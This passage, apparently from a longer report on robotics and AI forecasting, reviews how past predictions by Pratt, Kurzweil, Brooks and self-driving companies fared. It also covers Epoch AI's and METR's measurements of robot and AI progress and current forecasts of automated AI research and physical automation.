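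Minerals could run short sooner. Most robot motors contain rare-earth magnets, and Elon Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on these magnets had affected production of Optimus. If each humanoid needs 3 kg of magnets, building 10 million a year would take 30,000 tonnes, roughly a tenth of current world production. That is manageable, but building 100 million a year would take roughly all of current production.

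Davidson and Hadshar answer that no shortage of resources has ever capped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. They add that the human body, which consists mostly of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, proves that capable machines don't need rare materials. But this record comes from economies that took decades to double. A new mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, and if the economy doubled every year, demand for its ore would grow a thousandfold in ten years.

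## How have forecasts based on convergence turned out, and what do forecasters expect now?

In 2015 the roboticist Gill Pratt had just run the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest held by the US military's research agency in which robots had to turn a valve, climb stairs and drive a car. Many of the robots fell over, but Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, compared the state of robotics to the period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified very quickly. One theory attributes that diversification to the evolution of vision, and robots were just then gaining the ability to see.

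Pratt listed eight technologies that robots depend on, all improving quickly and mostly for reasons unrelated to robots. Two newer methods could build on them in a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth": cloud robotics, in which every robot learns from the experience of all the others, and deep learning, which trains large neural networks on very many examples.

### Eight trends, eleven years later

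Futurism's *8 Reasons Why We're About to See an Explosion in Robot Intelligence* gives some of the figures behind the list. The last column is a judgement of how much each trend has helped robots.

| Trend | What happened | Help to robots |
|---|---|---|
| Computing performance | Kept growing, mainly through graphics chips | Large |
| Design software and computer-controlled manufacturing | Hobbyists can print a simple robot arm with parts for little more than $100 | Moderate |
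| Energy storage | Battery packs cost less than a tenth of their 2010 price | Moderate |
| Power efficiency of electronics | Robots can carry computers that run large neural networks | Large |
| Wireless communication | Average Wi-Fi speed tripled from 2014 to 2018; the forecast was a doubling | Small |
| Scale of the internet | 2.4 connected devices per person in 2018; the forecast was three by 2019 | Large, through its content |
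| Data storage | Kept growing | Small |
| The world's computing power | Grew enormously in AI data centres | Large |

The trends themselves mostly held up. Nvidia's small computers for robots went from about 1 trillion calculations a second in 2015 to about 2,000 trillion in 2025, although the newer figure is for much less precise calculations and the newer machine uses up to 130 watts, compared with about 10. Pratt put the whole world's computing power at 10²¹ instructions a second. A million of Nvidia's H100 chips do roughly that many calculations a second, and some companies now own more than a million AI chips each.

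Robots benefited less evenly. More storage helped little because robots had few recordings to store. Batteries got cheap, but those in the best four-legged robots still last only about two hours. The internet helped most by supplying the text and pictures from which robot models like RT-2 learned about objects, a contribution that counting connected devices would not have measured.

### Did robots learn from one another?

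Pratt starts the argument for cloud robotics by noting that people communicate at about 10 bits a second, while robots can exchange more than a billion bits a second. A new robot could therefore receive in moments what a person takes decades to learn, and share its own discoveries almost immediately.

The connections did get fast enough, but experience turned out to be hard to reuse. Robots differ in their arms, grippers and camera angles, so a recording from one may not suit another. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a large group of universities pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. A model trained on the collection succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. One robot's data did help another, but researchers had combined old datasets rather than having robots share experience as they worked. AgiBot's shelf-stocking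 robots came closer to Pratt's idea, but four of them learned only 2.4 times as fast as one.

Cloud robotics also included three ideas that don't need a large fleet. Robots would search stored memories for situations like the current one, practise in simulation, and learn from people. Neural networks mostly replaced the search, because training compresses the memories into the network. Simulation became standard for teaching robots to walk. Learning from people advanced the most and supplied all the data for Generalist's base models.

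Sharing is the only one of these ideas that becomes more effective as the number of robots grows, so the "virtuous cycle" depends on it. But robots gained more from simulation and from people, and neither creates such a cycle.

Deep learning has done what Pratt expected and more, at least for games, language and pictures. Afflictor's *Is A Cambrian Explosion Coming For Robotics?* includes his answer to Rodney Brooks's objection that a program which beats every human at chess can't even play tic-tac-toe. Pratt replied that deep learning uses general methods with little built-in knowledge of the task, and that its progress had surprised even experts. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero program used the same method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

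### A condition and no date

According to Afflictor, Pratt expected the field to speed up once somebody solved the "generalizable knowledge representation problem". A robot that had learned to open one door would then be able to apply some of that learning to any other door.

Language models have solved much of the problem for facts and concepts. They can supply a robot with the knowledge that a door may have a knob or a lever, and which way each turns. They haven't solved it for movement, as GPT-6 Astra's trouble with precise tasks showed. Since half the condition is still unmet, a defender of Pratt can argue that the explosion is yet to come.

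The forecast is also hard to refute because it has no date. Hsu's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* quotes Pratt as writing that "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict." Toyota soon gave him $1 billion to set up a research institute. He was less guarded in Quartz's *The robots are coming—to save your life*, which reported his belief that robots would before long help around the home and drive people to work. Eleven years later, robotaxis drive people to work in some cities, and home robots vacuum floors and mow lawns.

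The number of industrial robots did start to grow faster. It rose from about 0.9 million in 2005 to 1.6 million in 2015 and 5 million in 2025, so average growth increased from about 6% a year to about 12%. But the financial crisis slowed growth in the first decade, Chinese factories bought many of the later robots, and most of those repeat movements that an engineer programmed. Pratt's two methods therefore contributed little to the rise, and growth has since slowed again.

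### Kurzweil and Diamandis

Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 2001 essay that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of the human brain's speed. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card from 2025, does about 5.6×10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, or about 1/350 of that. With the low-precision 4-bit numbers that neural networks can often use, it does about 9×10¹⁴, still only about 1/20 of what he predicted.

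AI became very capable anyway, because companies spent billions of dollars on data centres. Much of the progress that Kurzweil expected from cheaper computing came instead from spending, the term N in his equations.

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of the predictions for 2009 and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted fewer than half of the 2009 predictions they checked, and judged more than half of those for 2019 to be plainly false. The book predicted that by 2019 household robots would be common and reliable, and automated driving systems would cover nearly all roads.

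Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029, has held up far better. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. Few people would now call the date absurd, though Kurzweil's formal bet on the question isn't settled because it requires two-hour interviews.

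The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has popularised the same way of thinking. In a 2015 post about the world in 2025, he predicted 100 billion connected devices, each with a dozen or more sensors. There were about 20 billion devices. He also predicted, roughly correctly, that people would have an AI assistant with access to their conversations and email. Both forecasters' predictions about software have been much more accurate than those about physical machines.

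### Dates for self-driving cars

Driving shows the same problem within one industry, and here the sceptics made a mistake too.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | 2012 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford: a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021 | 2016 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
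| Rodney Brooks: no driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | January 2018 | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar: up to 20,000 cars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | March 2018 | About 40,000 trips a day in 2025 |
| Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | Nearly 2 million driverless miles in total by September 2026 |

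The companies had cheaper sensors, better neural networks and a lot of data, largely as they had expected. They underestimated how long it would take to handle rare situations and to show that a car is safe. Brin's forecast came true three years late in one suburban area, and Waymo and Jaguar's forecast was still too high by a factor of 25 several years after its target date.

Brooks has reviewed his own forecasts every January since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He does not fully accept that Waymo proved him wrong. He puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but depend on people the company doesn't mention.

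A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 made those people's role more visible. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a surge in these requests caused delays and added to the congestion. Brooks also describes an app that pays people about $20 to help stranded cars, for example by closing a door a passenger left open.

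Passengers still got the taxi service Brooks had said they wouldn't get until 2032. His objection matters more for the economics, because a taxi that often needs human help doesn't save much labour. Brooks says the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business is profitable, but Waymo doesn't publish that rate.

Brooks was also too dismissive of Tesla, saying in January that it was not on a path to a real service. By autumn it was carrying passengers in cars without steering wheels, though Waymo had driven far more driverless miles. Brooks admits two larger surprises. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would come from a paper already published, but he didn't foresee that it would be language models. He also didn't foresee that the Falcon 9 rocket would go from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. That growth of 38% a year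 shows that complicated hardware doesn't always spread slowly.

In 2026 Brooks dropped his long tables of dated predictions, partly because few dates remained and partly because, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, many things had gone in directions that nobody expected. His newer forecasts are harder to score. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he gives no test for "pathetic".

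His colleague Benjie Holson did set a test, made up of household tasks such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, which he thought would need force sensing or better hands. Robots passed much of it within months. Physical Intelligence's robots did both of those tasks with cameras and simple grippers. "I wildly underestimated what's possible," Holson says of such machines in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

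### What robots could do in 2026

Those robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average, and none was shown opening an unfamiliar lock. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked for this kind of gap between a demonstration and a useful skill. They graded 14 tasks in February 2026, using the best robot they could find for each. They counted only machines that act without human control, which excludes most factory robots.

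| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
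| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades. A robot can safely be 10 cm off its path when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. The only object-handling task in commercial use is in warehouses, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Interviews with roboticists suggested that such machines succeed more than 99% of the time.

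Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Pratt set a similar condition in 2015. In one sign of progress, a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But no robot had shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few examples by building on what it already knew, and none had tried the complete PC task.

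Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but this matters less than it appears to in videos. A robot that works 20 hours a day makes up for some of the difference, and chores such as laundry rarely need to be done quickly.

Robots can look largely incapable or nearly perfect, depending on which tasks are tested. A robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. Two months after the Epoch AI review, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, citing Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Both figures can be true because napkins are flat, light and much alike. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute behind the index, describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early.

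### Are physical skills catching up?

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, compares AI progress across fields. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months, while the time horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months.

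Over a longer period, from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software doubled every 196 days, according to METR (2026). At that rate it would grow about 640-fold in five years, while Tesla's would grow only eightfold. Driving would improve steadily, but the ratio of software's time horizon to Tesla's would still grow 80-fold.

Skills like driving also need far more than 50% reliability. METR assumes that a car fails at a constant rate, so if the average time between failures is k, the chance of driving for a time t without one is

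e^(−t/k).

If failures occur at a constant rate, a car that completes a one-hour drive half the time must go about 690 times longer between failures, on average, to complete it 99.9% of the time. That takes 9.4 doublings, or nearly 16 years at one doubling every 20 months.

Waymo's record shows that this is a poor forecast for driving as a whole. METR used Tesla owners' reports of how often they took over from the software, because Waymo doesn't publish comparable data, and acknowledged that Waymo was probably far ahead. The owners may also have used the software mainly where they expected it to work. Tesla's trend covers only one company, whose cars use few kinds of sensor, and it ends in 2025.

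The software trend has become hard to follow for the opposite reason, which is that the newest models are too capable for the test used to measure them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few tasks that long, so nobody can measure the present gap precisely.

Waymo's total driverless mileage has grown rapidly, though its percentage growth has slowed. The total rose from 7.1 million miles by October 2023 to 56.7 million by January 2025, 127 million by September 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. It doubled about every five months at first, then every seven and then every eight. This is limited evidence on whether physical progress is speeding up, because mileage measures how fast the service expanded and not how well the cars drive.

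There are strong signs that robots' ability to handle objects has improved faster since about 2023. Generalist's GEN-1 was far more reliable than the model the company had released five months earlier, and GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot far better than GPT-5.5 did. These jumps are larger than any robotics had seen for years, but they could be a one-time gain from adopting methods that language models already used. To distinguish that from acceleration, somebody would have to test each year's best robots on the same physical tasks for several years. Epoch AI could start by grading its 14 tasks again.

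So physical skills are probably improving faster than they did ten years ago, but software is improving faster still. METR found no clear case of slower-than-exponential progress in the fields it compared.

### What forecasters expect now

Robot makers are still the most optimistic about robots. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that humanoids would reach human-level ability within the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. With less than a month left, the best models complete about a fifth of the simulated tasks in the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Elon Musk expects to sell Tesla's Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027. Yann LeCun said in January that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics says the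 idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed.

Morgan Stanley projects nearly 1 billion humanoid robots by 2050. If about 75,000 exist at the end of 2026, reaching that number takes 13.7 doublings, or one every 21 months. Production has recently been doubling every six months. The projection makes an ambitious assumption about demand, but it doesn't require growth to accelerate.

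Forecasts for AI as a whole have moved much closer to the present. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Automated research would then bring so much progress in one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

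Patel starts from fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and considers what progress there implies for AI research. That step doesn't involve robots or sensors. Readers objected that AI doesn't transform their own jobs like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that he has himself argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that it would be naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work.

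In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how fast AI will advance. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI better than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. But Erdil also expects that by next year AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. In Epoch AI's February review, robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure took about five times as long as people to fold simple items.

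Kokotajlo and Erdil treat the physical world differently. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* (2025) has AI automate AI research first and build a robot economy afterwards. The group's December 2025 forecasting model also focuses on coding and AI research. Erdil has argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work throughout the economy rather than from automating research. He also helped build GATE, a 2025 model from Epoch AI in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model does not represent sensors or robot hands separately.

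Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they agree that AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But on their view, a hospital could be offered a capable robot years before it settled who is liable for an accident and reorganised work around the machine.

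### Which forecasts depend on physical loops?

If robots in use add little to AI, and automated laboratories hardly speed up new hardware, Patel's and Kokotajlo's dates for superhuman AI research would barely move, because they rely on work inside data centres. These weak loops between AI, sensors and robots would, however, affect how much such an AI could do next. Patel's phrase "every field" leaves this unclear because it may or may not include surgeons and electricians. Building an AI that knows more about surgery than any surgeon is much easier than building a robot that can perform surgery.

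Erdil's 2040 date for full automation is more vulnerable to slow progress on hands or robot production. Full automation includes nursing, plumbing and construction, so such delays would push the date back even if AI handled all office work by 2030. Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion would be affected most, because it consists of a physical loop. Without that loop, their first stage, in which AI directs human workers, could still happen, but robots would multiply only as fast as people could build them.

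Kapoor and colleagues' argument would be weaker if robots could build and run new factories with few human workers, because a new company might then not have to wait for existing organisations to adapt. The company would still need land, permits and customers, so even a strong loop would not refute the argument.

Laundry will provide an early result. If robots can fold it at human speed by the end of 2027, Erdil's forecast will have been correct, but better AI and more recordings of people could achieve this without any feedback loop. It would be stronger evidence of the loops if robots already working in laundries had supplied the crucial data.
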